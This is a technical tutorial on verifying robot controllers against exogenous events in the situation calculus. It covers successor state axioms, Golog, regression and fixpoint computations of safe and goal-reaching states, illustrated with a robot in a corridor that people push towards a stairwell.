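# Verifying robot controllers against exogenous events with regression and fixpoints in the situation calculus

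## What are an action theory, a controller and an exogenous event?

A robot controller is a rule or program that picks the robot's next action. Verifying a controller means proving, before the robot runs, that the controller will keep it out of a stated kind of trouble, or bring it to a stated goal, in every course of events the designer has allowed for. A proof covers all of these courses of events, while testing covers only a sample, but a proof needs a description of the robot's world that is exact enough to reason from. Such descriptions can be written in the situation calculus, a logical language that dates from 1963. In it, every change comes from a named action, and things that happen to the robot, such as a door closing or a shove, have the same form as the robot's own moves.

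As an example, consider a robot in a corridor whose positions are whole numbers. A dock at position 0 holds the robot in place. A stairwell is at the other end, and a robot at position 6 or more has fallen down the stairs. The robot can only stay where it is or move back one position towards the dock. People passing through the corridor sometimes push it towards the stairs.

### Situations, fluents and axioms

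A situation is a history of actions, in the form of a term. S0 stands for the start, before anything has happened, and do(a, s) stands for what follows when action a happens in situation s. So the term

```
do(push(2), do(back, S0))
```

is the history in which the robot goes back one place and then someone pushes it two places forward. The order of events runs from the inside of the term outwards. A situation is not a snapshot: S0 and do(stay, S0) are different situations, although the robot stands in the same spot in both.

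A fluent is a property or quantity that actions can change, and it takes a situation as its last argument. The corridor robot needs only one fluent, pos, where pos(s) = 3 means that the robot is at position 3 in situation s. Other fluents are true or false, as Holding(x, s) would be for a robot with a gripper.

Not every action is possible everywhere. The predicate Poss(a, s) means that action a can happen in situation s, and each action has a precondition axiom that fixes when this is so. For going back it is

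```
Poss(back, s) ≡ pos(s) > 0
```

or in words: the robot can go back exactly when its position is above 0. The initial description gives what holds at the start, here pos(S0) = 3, "the robot starts at position 3". It could be vaguer. With 1 ≤ pos(S0) ≤ 3 in its place, anything that follows from the axioms holds for all three starting points. De Giacomo, Ternovska and Reiter (2019), in *Non-terminating processes in the situation calculus*, count this as a main advantage of the approach, since a robot rarely has complete information about the world around it.

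What remains is the effect of each action. An obvious first attempt is to write the effects down one at a time, with ⊃ for "implies":

```
pos(do(back, s)) = pos(s) − 1
pos(s) > 0  ⊃  pos(do(push(d), s)) = pos(s) + d
```

Both are true, but they don't imply that the robot is still in the same place after it stays put, or after someone pushes it while it is in the dock. Logic has no default by which things stay as they were, so the designer would have to add a frame axiom, which states what an action leaves unchanged, for nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) puts the number at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. That is a handful for the corridor, but ten thousand for a robot with 50 actions and 100 fluents. Nearly all of them would be trivial, such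 as "dropping a cup does not change the colour of the door", yet a theorem prover would have to deal with them all. The difficulty of writing and reasoning with so many axioms is called the frame problem.

The remedy that became standard comes from Ray Reiter, a logician at Toronto. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, collected all the effects on one fluent and then assumed that the collection is complete, so that the fluent changes in these ways and no others. The result is one successor state axiom for each fluent, which fixes its value after any action in terms of the action and of what held before. For the corridor robot's position it is:

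```
pos(do(a, s)) = k  ≡
     ( a = back  ∧  k = pos(s) − 1 )
  ∨  ∃d ( a = push(d)  ∧  pos(s) > 0  ∧  k = pos(s) + d )
  ∨  ( k = pos(s)  ∧  a ≠ back  ∧  ¬∃d ( a = push(d) ∧ pos(s) > 0 ) )
```

After action a, the robot is at position k exactly when one of three things is true: a was a step back and k is one less than the old position; a was a push of strength d on an undocked robot and k is d more than the old position; or a was neither of these and k is the old position.

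The last line replaces the frame axioms. When a is stay, the first two lines fail, because the theory also contains unique names axioms, which say that actions with different names are different actions, so stay is neither back nor a push. That leaves the last line, which gives k = pos(s). A designer who later adds a bell and a lamp to the robot does not have to change this axiom, since neither moves the robot.

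The saving depends on the completeness assumption, which is about the corridor as well as the logic. If a cleaner can pick the robot up and put it down at position 5, the axiom is false, and anything proved from it may be false too. The ConGolog paper, by De Giacomo and colleagues, sets aside two older difficulties, the ramification problem (indirect effects of actions) and the qualification problem (the open-ended list of things that might stop an action from working). It refers to separate work by Lin and Reiter for a compatible treatment.

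An action theory consists of the initial description, a precondition axiom for each action, a successor state axiom for each fluent, the unique names axioms, and a few general axioms about situations that are the same for every domain. One of these general axioms, the induction axiom, limits the situations to those reachable from the initial situation by a finite series of actions.

### Pushes as exogenous events

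An exogenous event is an action in the theory that the robot does not choose and cannot prevent. It has a name, a precondition and effects like any other action, and the only mark of its special status is a predicate, Exo, that the designer makes true of it. With that, the theory of the corridor robot is complete. Besides the successor state axiom for position it consists of:

```
pos(S0) = 3
Poss(stay, s)     ≡  True
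Poss(back, s)     ≡  pos(s) > 0
Poss(push(d), s)  ≡  0 ≤ d ≤ m
Exo(a)            ≡  ∃d ( a = push(d) )
```

Here d is a whole number and m is the strength of the hardest push, which is 2 unless another value is given. A push of strength 0 moves nothing and stands for a moment without a push. A docked robot can be pushed, but this has no effect. The axioms also allow a robot at position 7 to "go back" up the stairs to 6 and then to 5. This is harmless because the question will be whether the robot ever reaches position 6, not what it does afterwards.

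The axioms leave open how often pushes come. In the simplest treatment that De Giacomo and colleagues give, an exogenous event may occur whenever its precondition holds. Under that treatment, no controller could protect a robot anywhere outside the dock, because three pushes of strength 2 could carry it from position 1 to position 7 before it moved. Their refinement adds a second condition on when events occur, with separate axioms that can express complex patterns over time. A simpler convention is enough for the corridor. The robot acts first, and exactly one push, possibly of strength 0, follows each of its actions.

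The designer must also have thought of every event. In *KR & R*, their course slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) list among the limits of the basic calculus that it has no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events and no continuous actions. Their example of a continuous action is pushing an object from one place to another. In the corridor, a push changes the position directly from one whole number to another.

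Another way to model an environment that the robot does not control is to give each of the agent's actions an extra argument for the environment's reaction, as De Giacomo and Lespérance do in *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus*. In one of their examples, which is similar to the corridor, an agent on a track moves forward and the reaction determines whether it advances by one position or two. They find exogenous events cumbersome for this purpose. Modelling a coin toss with events requires an action flip whose only effect is to make the events head and tail possible, and then one of the two has to occur. This is a reasonable objection when the uncertainty is in the outcome of the agent's own action, but a push in the corridor doesn't result from anything the robot did, so it is more natural to describe it as a separate event. Under the convention of one push per action, the two approaches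 are much the same, since the push could be made a second argument of the robot's move.

### Controllers and Golog

A controller can be as simple as a table that lists an action for each position. For anything longer, a programming language helps. Golog, which Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, introduced, is a language whose basic steps are the actions of an action theory. The name, as Lespérance (2024), in *Golog & ConGolog*, explains, stands for "AlGOl in LOGic", after the early programming language Algol. An obvious program for the corridor robot is:

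```
while True do
    if pos > 0 then back else stay endIf
endWhile
```

Fluents inside a program omit their situation argument, so pos means the current position. The program sends the robot back towards the dock while it is outside and leaves it there once it arrives.

Golog builds programs like this from a few simple parts. A sequence δ1; δ2 runs the program δ1 and then δ2. A test φ? changes nothing in the world, and execution can pass it only if φ holds at that moment. A choice δ1 | δ2 runs either one, and a repetition δ\* runs δ any number of times, including none. The familiar constructs are abbreviations:

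```
if φ then δ1 else δ2 endIf   =   (φ? ; δ1) | (¬φ? ; δ2)
while φ do δ endWhile        =   (φ? ; δ)* ; ¬φ?
```

Both branches of the conditional are formally available, but only one can pass its test. The loop can end only by passing the final test ¬φ, so it must repeat as long as φ is true. When φ is True, as in the corridor program, the final test never succeeds and the loop never ends.

The original definition of a Golog program's meaning uses a relation Do(δ, s, s′), which is true when a run of δ that begins in s can finish in s′. For example, Do(δ1; δ2, s, s′) holds when δ1 can start in s and finish in some intermediate situation from which δ2 can go on to finish in s′. An endless program never finishes, so Do is false for every s′ and cannot distinguish a good endless controller from a bad one. The 1997 work therefore defines programs one step at a time, using a relation that links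 the remaining program and the situation before a step to the remaining program and the situation after it. This makes exogenous events easy to include, because an event such as a push changes the situation but not the remaining program.

Exogenous events can make a sensible-looking program fail. The ConGolog paper (ConGolog is Golog with concurrent processes) describes an elevator whose controller serves every floor with a lit call button and, once no button is lit, drives down to the first floor and stops. The calls are exogenous events. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that if someone presses a button while the elevator is on its way down, it still continues to the first floor and stops there. They fix this by having the controller check the buttons again after every floor. The bug can be found without a proof in a program of two loops, but the same mistake is much harder to spot in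 a long program.

A theory like the corridor robot's can be used to answer two questions. The first is whether a given program works. The program determines the robot's moves and only the pushes vary, so one bad series of pushes is enough to refute the program. The program above fails from position 3 when pushes can have strength 2. The robot moves back to 2, and a push takes it to 4. It moves back to 3, and a push takes it to 5. It then moves back to 4, and a push takes it to 6, down the stairs. The same program succeeds from position 1 because its first move reaches the dock.

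The other question is whether any controller works at all. The failed run doesn't settle this, because a better program might have survived from position 3. The robot needs only one good action at each step, but that action has to work against every push. De Giacomo and Lespérance call the agent's choices angelic nondeterminism ("there exists") and the environment's choices devilish nondeterminism ("for all"). Classical planning looks for a fixed list of moves worked out in advance, which is generally not enough here. From position 2, the plan "back, back" reaches the dock in an empty corridor but fails if someone pushes the robot between the two steps. A controller therefore has to respond to the robot's current position. For such a controller to exist, there must be an action such that, for every push, there is an action such that, for every push, and so on without end.

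### From 1963 to the 1997 paper

No formula of finite length can spell out an endless alternation, but a definition that refers to itself can capture it, and the idea is as old as the calculus. McCarthy (1963), in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, wrote his memo for the Advice Taker, a planned program that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts. He took the word "fluent" from Newton. A situation for him was the complete state of affairs at an instant, and the reading of situations as histories came later. To express what a person p can ultimately achieve he proposed, as a guide to his axioms, the recursion

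```
canult(p, π) = π ∨ can(p, cause(canult(p, π)))
```

p can ultimately bring about π if π already holds, or if p can bring about a situation from which p can ultimately bring about π. One of McCarthy's examples includes an opponent. The second player has a winning reply to either of the first player's two moves, and McCarthy derives that the second player can ultimately win.

The recursion has canult on both sides, so it is an equation, and a solution is a fixpoint, which is something that one more round of the definition leaves unchanged. Giuseppe De Giacomo, Eugenia Ternovskaia (now Ternovska) and Reiter applied fixpoints to robot programs in a paper for a workshop of the 1997 AAAI conference. They observed that many robot programs are designed to run forever. Their example program fetched coffee on request, and another request could always come. They showed that fixpoints can express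 what such a program should guarantee, in the same logic that describes the actions and the program. The workshop had no formal proceedings, and the paper circulated as a much-cited manuscript until a journal published a revised version, online in 2019 and in its 2020 volume.

In *A Logic for Non-Terminating Golog Programs*, Claßen and Lakemeyer (2008) observed that under the 1997 approach, someone still had to prove each stated property by hand, with an argument outside the logic. De Giacomo and colleagues write in the journal version that no effective techniques existed in 1997 except for the easy case of a finite set of objects known in advance. The corridor robot falls outside that case because its positions are whole numbers with no upper limit. Automating such proofs requires computing with whole sets of positions at once. The basic step is regression, which rewrites a condition on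 the state after an action as a condition on the state before it.

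## How does one step of regression allow for events the robot does not control?

The regression of a condition φ through an action a is the condition that holds before a exactly when φ holds after it. In an example from *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025), an object C is broken after a robot drops it if and only if C was fragile or already broken, so the regression of "C is broken" through drop(C) is "C is fragile or C is broken". This condition comes directly from the right-hand side of the successor state axiom for "broken", with drop(C) as the action.

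### Regression by substitution

To regress φ through a, replace each fluent in φ by the right-hand side of its successor state axiom, with a filled in, and leave the logical words around the fluents alone. *Exploiting First-Order Regression in Inductive Policy Selection* (2012) defines the operation clause by clause. With R[φ, a] for the regression of φ through a, the clauses are:

```
R[F(x), a]   =  right-hand side of F's successor state axiom, for action a
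R[¬φ, a]     =  ¬R[φ, a]
R[φ ∧ ψ, a]  =  R[φ, a] ∧ R[ψ, a]
R[∃x φ, a]   =  ∃x R[φ, a]
R[φ, a]      =  φ     if φ mentions no fluent
```

Formulas here omit the situation argument of their fluents, as tests in Golog programs do, and φ[s] is φ with the situation s restored as that argument.

Take the condition pos ≤ 5, which means that the robot has not fallen down the stairs, and the action push(2). With push(2) in place of a, the successor state axiom for position becomes:

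```
pos(do(push(2), s)) = k  ≡
     ( push(2) = back  ∧  k = pos(s) − 1 )
  ∨  ∃d ( push(2) = push(d)  ∧  pos(s) > 0  ∧  k = pos(s) + d )
  ∨  ( k = pos(s)  ∧  push(2) ≠ back  ∧  ¬∃d ( push(2) = push(d) ∧ pos(s) > 0 ) )
```

The unique names axioms remove most of this. A push is not a step back, so the line with k = pos(s) − 1 is false, and push(2) = push(d) holds only when d is 2. Either the robot was outside the dock and k is pos(s) + 2, or it was in the dock and k is pos(s). The new position is at most 5 when

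```
( pos > 0  ∧  pos + 2 ≤ 5 )  ∨  ( pos ≤ 0  ∧  pos ≤ 5 )
```

and this simplifies to pos ≤ 3. A robot at position 3 survives a push of strength 2, and a robot at position 4 does not.

Regression needs the axiom because just subtracting 2 from the bound works here but fails for pos ≤ 1. In that case subtraction gives pos ≤ −1, while regression gives pos ≤ 0, because a push doesn't move a docked robot. *Reasoning about Probabilities in Dynamic Systems using Goal Regression* (2013) has a similar boundary case in its example of a robot that drives towards a wall and stops when it gets there. If h is the distance to the wall, the distance after fwd(z) is max(0, h − z). Regressing "the distance is 0" through fwd(2) therefore gives "the distance is at most 2", so a single later distance corresponds to a range of earlier ones.

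Repeated substitution takes a condition back through a series of actions to the start. Reiter's regression theorem turns this into a method of proof. Let D be the action theory, D0 its initial description, Duna its unique names axioms, and R\* the operation of regressing all the way back to S0. The theorem, in the form that *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) gives, is:

```
D ⊨ φ[do([a1, …, an], S0)]   if and only if   D0 ∪ Duna ⊨ R*[ φ[do([a1, …, an], S0)] ]
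```

The sign ⊨ means "entails", and do([a1, …, an], S0) is the history in which a1 to an happen in that order. Suppose the robot moves back one place and then someone pushes it with strength 2. Regressing pos ≤ 5 through the push gives pos ≤ 3, and regressing that through the step back gives pos − 1 ≤ 3, or pos ≤ 4. The initial description, pos(S0) = 3, entails this, and so would the less specific 1 ≤ pos(S0) ≤ 3. This final check needs neither the successor state axioms nor the induction axiom. Avoiding the induction axiom helps because that axiom quantifies over all properties of situations, which puts it outside first-order logic, where most theorem provers work. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which extends the theorem to what an agent ought to do, calls regression the most crucial theorem-proving tool in the situation calculus.

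The theorem covers only regressable formulas, and De Giacomo and Lespérance list the conditions. Every situation in the formula must be a definite series of actions from S0, and every use of Poss must name the type of its action. The formula may not quantify over situations or compare two situations for equality or order. Numbers inside an action can be variables, so "for every d from 0 to 2, pos ≤ 5 after push(d)" is regressable, but "pos ≤ 5 in every later situation" is not because it quantifies over situations. Staying safe forever is a condition of this second kind, so verification has to repeat the regression step.

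A verifier also wants an answer for every position the robot might be in, not only the starting one. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) points out that φ[do(a, s)] and R[φ, a][s] are equivalent for every situation s, so the regressed formula can be evaluated in any situation. So pos ≤ 3 describes all the states from which the robot survives a push of strength 2, however it got there. Progression works in the opposite direction, updating the description of the world after each action. *Logic, Probability and Action* reports the argument that progression suits long-lived robots better because regressed formulas can become very long. That makes sense for a robot that needs to know what is true now, but verification starts with a condition and looks for the states that lead to it, as regression does.

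### The one-step guarantee

Regression does not check whether an action is possible. A robot at position 0 cannot go back, but the successor state axiom still gives −1 as the result. Poss therefore has to be added separately, and it is added differently for the robot's actions than for events.

An action a of the robot must be possible and lead to φ, so its condition is Poss(a) ∧ R[φ, a]. If the ∧ were an implication, the robot could meet any condition by picking an action it cannot perform. An event e must lead to φ only if it is possible, so its condition is Poss(e) ⊃ R[φ, e]. If this were a conjunction, the robot would fail just because some event, such as a push of strength 50, is impossible.

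The one-step guarantee combines the two. It is true when the robot has some possible action after which φ holds whatever event comes next:

```
Step(φ)   =  ⋁A ∃x ( Poss(A(x))  ∧  R[ Every(φ), A(x) ] )
Every(φ)  =  ⋀B ∀y ( Poss(B(y))  ⊃  R[φ, B(y)] )
```

The large ∨ is a disjunction over the robot's action types A, and ∃x covers their parameters. The large ∧ is a conjunction over the event types B, and ∀y covers their parameters. Poss(A(x)) stands for the right-hand side of A's precondition axiom. Every(φ) is evaluated after the robot's action and before the event, so an event's precondition applies to the state that the robot's action produces. Regression can't handle variables that range over actions, so the formula lists the action types instead. This is possible because an action theory has finitely many action types.

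The corridor robot has the actions stay and back, neither with a parameter, and one type of event. With pushes of strength up to 2, the calculation for pos ≤ 5 is short:

```
Every(pos ≤ 5)  =  ∀d ( 0 ≤ d ≤ 2  ⊃  R[pos ≤ 5, push(d)] )   ≡   pos ≤ 3
Step(pos ≤ 5)   =  ( True ∧ pos ≤ 3 )  ∨  ( pos > 0 ∧ pos − 1 ≤ 3 )   ≡   pos ≤ 4
```

The first line depends only on the hardest push. In the second line, staying works from positions up to 3, and going back works from positions up to 4. Neither works from position 5, because a robot that goes back to 4 can still be pushed to 6. The result pos ≤ 4 covers only one round, so a robot at 4 may well be lost in the next.

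The order of the two quantifiers matters. Suppose the robot has to be at exactly position 3 after each round, and pushes have strength 0 or 1. From position 3, staying fails if the push has strength 1, and going back fails if it has strength 0. No single action works for both pushes, so the one-step guarantee is false. Swapping the quantifiers gives the claim "for every push there is an action after which the robot is at 3". This is true, because a robot that knows the push before it moves can stay if the strength will be 0 and go back if it will be 1.

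The guarantee implies the swapped claim, but not the other way round, so a verifier that checked the swapped claim instead could approve a task that no real controller can carry out. A designer who tested the operator only on pos ≤ 5 in the corridor would miss this mistake. Both orders give the same answer for that condition, since going back never leaves the robot nearer to the stairs than staying does, whatever the push.

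### Events alongside a program

Step fixes the order as one action followed by one event. The corridor's action theory does not enforce that order, but a designer can add it to the formal model using any of three constructions.

ConGolog treats events as the work of a second program, which runs at the same time as the controller. De Giacomo and colleagues (2000), in the ConGolog paper, define this program as

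```
δexo  =  (πa. Exo(a)? ; a)*
```

The symbol π stands for a free choice of value, so δexo picks an exogenous event, performs it, and repeats this any number of times. The whole system is δ ‖ δexo, where δ is the controller and ‖ means that the steps of the two programs can interleave in any pattern. All the events may come before the controller's first step, one may follow each step, or none may occur. *Reasoning about concurrent execution, prioritized interrupts, and exogenous actions*, an earlier paper by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, puts events directly into the definition of a program step, so that they can happen before any action or while the program waits for a condition. In that version no event can follow the program's last action, whereas a separate δexo can continue after the controller has finished. A robot that ends its program at position 5 is therefore safe at the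 end of the run in the earlier version, but not when δexo is a separate program.

Interleaving could also let an event occur between a test and the action that depends on it. For example, if the test and the action in "if pos ≤ 3 then stay else back" are separate steps, the robot can pass the test at position 3, be pushed to position 5, and then stay there because of the outdated test. ConGolog prevents this for conditionals and loops by making the test and the first action after it a single indivisible step.

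Interleaving has a more serious weakness as a basis for guarantees. The relation Do(δ ‖ δexo, s, s′) is true when some run ends in s′, and that run may succeed only because events happen at the right times. De Giacomo and Lespérance observe that this amounts to assuming a cooperative environment. An alternative is to require the goal at the end of every run, as the ConGolog paper does in its claim about two robots lifting a table. That is right for a controller with no open choices. But if the controller contains the choice stay | back, "every run" includes the runs in which the robot chooses badly. Because Do treats the robot's choices and the environment's alike, it cannot directly express "some action, then every event".

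### Turns in a game

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce (2010), in *Situation Calculus-based Programs for Representing and Reasoning about Game Structures*, keep the choices apart by giving every action an owner. A function agent(a) returns the agent whose action a is, and a predicate Legal picks out the histories that follow the rules of the game. Legal is stricter than Poss: a chess player can physically move twice in a row, but the second move is illegal. The designer writes the axioms for Legal, and these must guarantee that every legal action is possible, that a legal history has no illegal part, and that only one agent can act at a time. Whose turn it is then follows by definition:

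```
Control(g, s)  =  ∃a ( agent(a) = g  ∧  Legal(do(a, s)) )
```

Agent g is in control in s if g has a legal move there. On this basis the paper defines an operator for what a group of agents can ensure with the next move. For a group consisting only of the robot, with env as the other player and now for the current situation, it is:

```
⟨⟨robot⟩⟩○φ  =
     ( Control(robot, now)  ∧
       ∃a ( agent(a) = robot  ∧  Legal(do(a, now))  ∧  φ[do(a, now)] ) )
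  ∨  ( Control(env, now)  ∧
       ∀a ( agent(a) = env  ∧  Legal(do(a, now))  ⊃  φ[do(a, now)] ) )
```

At least one move must be good when it is the robot's turn, and every move must be good when it is the environment's. If Legal and φ are regressable, so is the whole formula. Regressing it means replacing ∃a with a disjunction over action types, with existential quantifiers over their parameters, replacing ∀a with a conjunction over action types, with universal quantifiers over their parameters, and regressing Control, Legal and φ in place.

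Unlike Step, the operator covers one move and not a whole round. In the corridor, ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩○⟨⟨robot⟩⟩○φ, evaluated on the robot's turn, is the one-step guarantee: some action of the robot, then every push. To write the turns into the theory, the simplest device is a fluent turn with the successor state axiom

```
turn(do(a, s)) = env   ≡   agent(a) = robot
```

and a rule that a move is legal if it extends a legal history, is possible, and belongs to the agent whose turn it is.

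Checking a condition after every move is safer than checking it after every round. The environment can legitimately move first, so that the robot reacts to a push that has already happened. If the robot is at position 4, a push of strength 2 takes it to 6 and a step back takes it to 5. The condition pos ≤ 5 is then true at the end of the round even though the robot has fallen down the stairs, because the axioms let it climb up again. If the robot moves first, the end-of-round check cannot miss a fall this way, because neither of the robot's actions brings it nearer to the stairs.

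Strict alternation is only one possible rule for who acts next. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Pearce use it for noughts and crosses, but in their treatment of planning the environment decides when the agent gets to act. If the environment's moves are pushes, it could then push the robot three times in a row, or keep pushing for ever. For agents that act simultaneously, they suggest a round in which the agents choose one after the other. For agents that compete to act next, they suggest adding a player, a kind of game master, who picks which one acts. The framework accommodates all these rules, but the designer has to choose one before a question about guarantees has a definite answer.

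### Reactions as parameters

De Giacomo and Lespérance regard games as "overkill" when the only uncertainty is how an action turns out. They also find exogenous events cumbersome for this purpose because of the bookkeeping. In the coin toss, the theory has to record that a toss is under way so that exactly one outcome follows before anything else happens. The fluent *turn* in the corridor is the same kind of bookkeeping.

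In their alternative, the robot chooses A(x), the environment chooses the reaction e as an extra argument, and what happens is the complete action A(x, e), which is deterministic. The idea has a forerunner in Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*. There, a robot that tries to advance by a distance x actually performs advance(x, y), where y is the distance it really covers and is not under its control. In that account the robot also doesn't learn y until it uses its sensors. De Giacomo and Lespérance leave sensing aside and concentrate on separating the two choices. They write Doag(A(x), s, s′) when the robot's action A(x) can lead from s to s′, which means that some possible reaction completes the action and s′ is the result. With this they define

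```
CertainlyAfter(A(x), φ, s)  =  ∀s′ ( Doag(A(x), s, s′)  ⊃  φ[s′] )
PossiblyAfter(A(x), φ, s)   =  ∃s′ ( Doag(A(x), s, s′)  ∧  φ[s′] )
```

CertainlyAfter means that φ holds after every reaction, and PossiblyAfter means that it holds after at least one. In the corridor example, the push can be treated as a reaction, so that back(d) is a step back followed by a push of strength d. At position 4, pos ≤ 5 is certainly true after going back but only possibly true after staying, because it then holds only if the push is weaker than 2. The one-step guarantee is that the robot can perform some action A(x) after which φ is certainly true.

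Both definitions quantify over situations, which regressable formulas may not do. De Giacomo and Lespérance prove that, for a given series of actions, one can replace "for every resulting situation" with "for every reaction" and then regress as usual. A theory with reactions is formally still an ordinary action theory, so every known result about action theories applies to it. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance build on this in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) to relate detailed theories to simpler ones, and *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) uses it to determine which action caused an outcome.

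The 2023 paper's example is a driver who may get a flat tyre on the way from one place to another. The parameter suits this example because the driving causes the puncture. In the corridor it would mean extra work, because the designer would have to write the effect of a push into stay, back and every action the robot acquires later. If pushes are separate events, one clause of the successor state axiom covers them all.

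### Guarantees that hold vacuously

A claim about all events is true when there are no events. Suppose a designer decides that a push of strength 0 is not really a push, and that nobody can push a docked robot, and changes the precondition to

```
Poss(push(d), s)  ≡  1 ≤ d ≤ m  ∧  pos(s) > 0
```

This simplification gives the wrong result when no push is possible. Consider a robot at position 1 and the condition pos = 100. The robot goes back into the dock, where no push is possible, so "every possible push leads to position 100" is vacuously true. Step(pos = 100) is therefore true at position 1, and the formula wrongly implies that the robot can guarantee reaching position 100 in one round.

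The 2010 operator prevents this with Control. The environment's half of the definition contains Control(env, now), which is false when the environment has no legal move, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩○φ is false in the dock on the environment's turn. This is the safer error, but it makes every φ fail there, including pos ≤ 5, so the safest place in the corridor counts as a failure. The corridor's theory avoids this by including push(0), which gives the environment a move that changes nothing.

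De Giacomo and Lespérance put the safeguard into the theory and not into the operator. Let Possag(A(x), s) be the condition under which the agent can perform A(x). They require that

```
Possag(A(x), s)  ⊃  ∃e Poss(A(x, e), s)
```

follow from the axioms for every action of the agent. This is the reaction-existence requirement: if the agent can act, some reaction completes the action. A companion requirement is that Poss(A(x, e), s) imply Possag(A(x), s), so that no reaction makes an otherwise impossible action possible. The designer has to check both. A corridor theory in which a robot could step into the dock but no reaction could follow would fail the check before anyone asked it about position 100.

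The requirement doesn't cover the later steps of a longer plan, which may be impossible. For example, if the robot is at position 1 and the plan is "back, back", the robot is in the dock after one step and can't go back any further. The plan has no complete run, so CertainlyAfter is true of it for any φ. De Giacomo and Lespérance therefore define a stronger notion, ForcesAfter, which adds that the agent can carry out the whole plan whatever the reactions. They compare the two notions to partial correctness of a program (if it finishes, the result is right) and total correctness (it finishes, and the result is right).

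A contradictory theory would also make every guarantee true. By a standard theorem that De Giacomo and Lespérance cite, an action theory is satisfiable exactly when its initial description and unique names axioms are. For a numerical fluent such as pos, the successor state axiom must also yield exactly one value after each action, as the corridor's does.

### How many events fit between two actions?

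Step allows one event after each action. Applying Every twice inside the formula allows two events, and applying it three times allows three. With pushes of strength up to 2, the robot can guarantee pos ≤ 5 at the end of the round from position 4 or less if one push follows its action, from 2 or less if two do, and only from 1 or less if three do. More pushes do not lower this limit further, because a robot at position 1 can go into the dock, where no push can move it.

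If there is no limit at all, the operator becomes

```
StepAny(φ)[s]  =  ∃a ( ¬Exo(a)  ∧  Poss(a, s)  ∧  ∀s′ ( do(a, s) ⊑exo s′  ⊃  φ[s′] ) )
```

where do(a, s) ⊑exo s′ means that s′ is either do(a, s) itself or a situation that follows from it by finitely many possible exogenous events. The universal quantifier now ranges over situations, and here one cannot trade it for a quantifier over a single event, so the formula isn't regressable. Proving such a claim directly requires the induction axiom. Kelly and Pearce (2007), in *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, deal with this problem. They call a property persistent if it goes on holding whatever further actions of a given kind occur, and they give an algorithm that reduces questions about persistence to an equivalent form without quantifiers over situations, using only first-order reasoning. In the corridor one can find the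 persistent part of pos ≤ 5 by hand. Applying Every again and again gives pos ≤ 3, then pos ≤ 1, then pos ≤ 0, and then pos ≤ 0 once more. Only a docked robot is safe from unlimited pushes.

Whether Step or StepAny is the right operator depends on the corridor, not on the logic. A robot that takes ten seconds to move back one place will meet more people per action than one that takes half a second, and neither operator represents how long an action takes. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) combines the situation calculus with a logic of measured time and constructs controllers that meet timing constraints whatever the environment does, although Hofmann reports that this general method does not scale well.

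The corridor robot can do without a clock because pushes add up. Two pushes of strength up to 2 have the same effect as one push of strength up to 4, so a designer can model one push per action and treat m as the furthest that passers-by can move the robot in the time one action takes. This would not work for events whose order matters, such as one person closing a door and another locking it. For those, the designer has to decide how many events to allow per action.

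## How does repeating the step find the safe states and the goal-reaching states?

Step(φ) covers one round, in which the robot acts, one event follows, and φ then holds. Step(Step(φ)) covers two, and checking that a robot can stay out of the stairwell forever requires a formula for every number of rounds. The method computes these formulas in order and compares each with the previous one. Once two consecutive formulas are equivalent, all later ones are equivalent to them, so a finite computation covers an endless run.

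### The two loops

To find the safe states, begin with every state that is not bad. In some of these the robot is already lost, because after each of its actions some event can lead to a bad state. Remove them. Other states may have depended on the ones just removed, so check again, and go on until a round removes nothing:

```
Safe(Bad):
    X    := ¬Bad
    Xnew := ¬Bad ∧ Step(X)
    while X and Xnew are not equivalent:
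        X    := Xnew
        Xnew := ¬Bad ∧ Step(X)
    return X
```

The goal-reaching states grow instead of shrinking. Begin with the goal, add every state from which the robot can force the goal in one round, then every state from which it can force its way into the enlarged set, and stop when a round adds nothing:

```
Reach(Goal):
    X    := Goal
    Xnew := Goal ∨ Step(X)
    while X and Xnew are not equivalent:
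        X    := Xnew
        Xnew := Goal ∨ Step(X)
    return X
```

The successive values of X are the approximants X0, X1, X2 and so on. In the safety loop, Xi describes the states from which the robot can avoid the bad condition for at least i rounds. In the reaching loop, Xi describes the states from which the robot can guarantee reaching the goal within i rounds. The reaching loop has the same form as McCarthy's 1963 recursion.

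In their 2010 paper on game structures, De Giacomo and colleagues start the safety loop from True and the reaching loop from False, unlike the loops above, but the final results are the same. For safety, their first round gives ¬Bad without the states in which the robot has no possible action, and the loop above removes those states one round later. For reaching, their first round gives Goal ∨ Step(False), which is equivalent to Goal as long as the robot can never guarantee something impossible. If no push were possible in the dock, any guarantee there would hold vacuously, and either version of the loop would count position 1 as goal-reaching for every goal.

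### Staying out of the stairwell

The bad condition in the corridor is pos ≥ 6, so the safety loop starts from pos ≤ 5. Suppose first that pushes have strength 0 or 1, which means at most one push(1) after each of the robot's actions:

```
Every(pos ≤ 5)  ≡  pos ≤ 4
Step(pos ≤ 5)   ≡  ( pos ≤ 4 )  ∨  ( pos > 0 ∧ pos − 1 ≤ 4 )  ≡  pos ≤ 5
```

The new approximant is equivalent to the old one, so the loop ends at its first test. All positions from 0 to 5 are safe. Even at position 5, on the edge of the stairs, the robot can go back to 4, and at worst someone pushes it to 5 again.

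With pushes of strength up to 2, the loop takes longer:

```
X0  =  pos ≤ 5
X1  ≡  pos ≤ 4
X2  ≡  pos ≤ 3
X3  ≡  pos ≤ 2
X4  ≡  pos ≤ 1
X5  ≡  pos ≤ 1
```

The bound falls by one each round because the robot moves one place closer to the dock and the hardest push moves it two places away. The bound stops falling at 1 because the robot can step from position 1 into the dock before the next push, and people can't push it out of the dock. Step(pos ≤ 1) is therefore pos ≤ 1 again, and only positions 0 and 1 are safe. If people could also push the robot out of the dock, no position would be safe.

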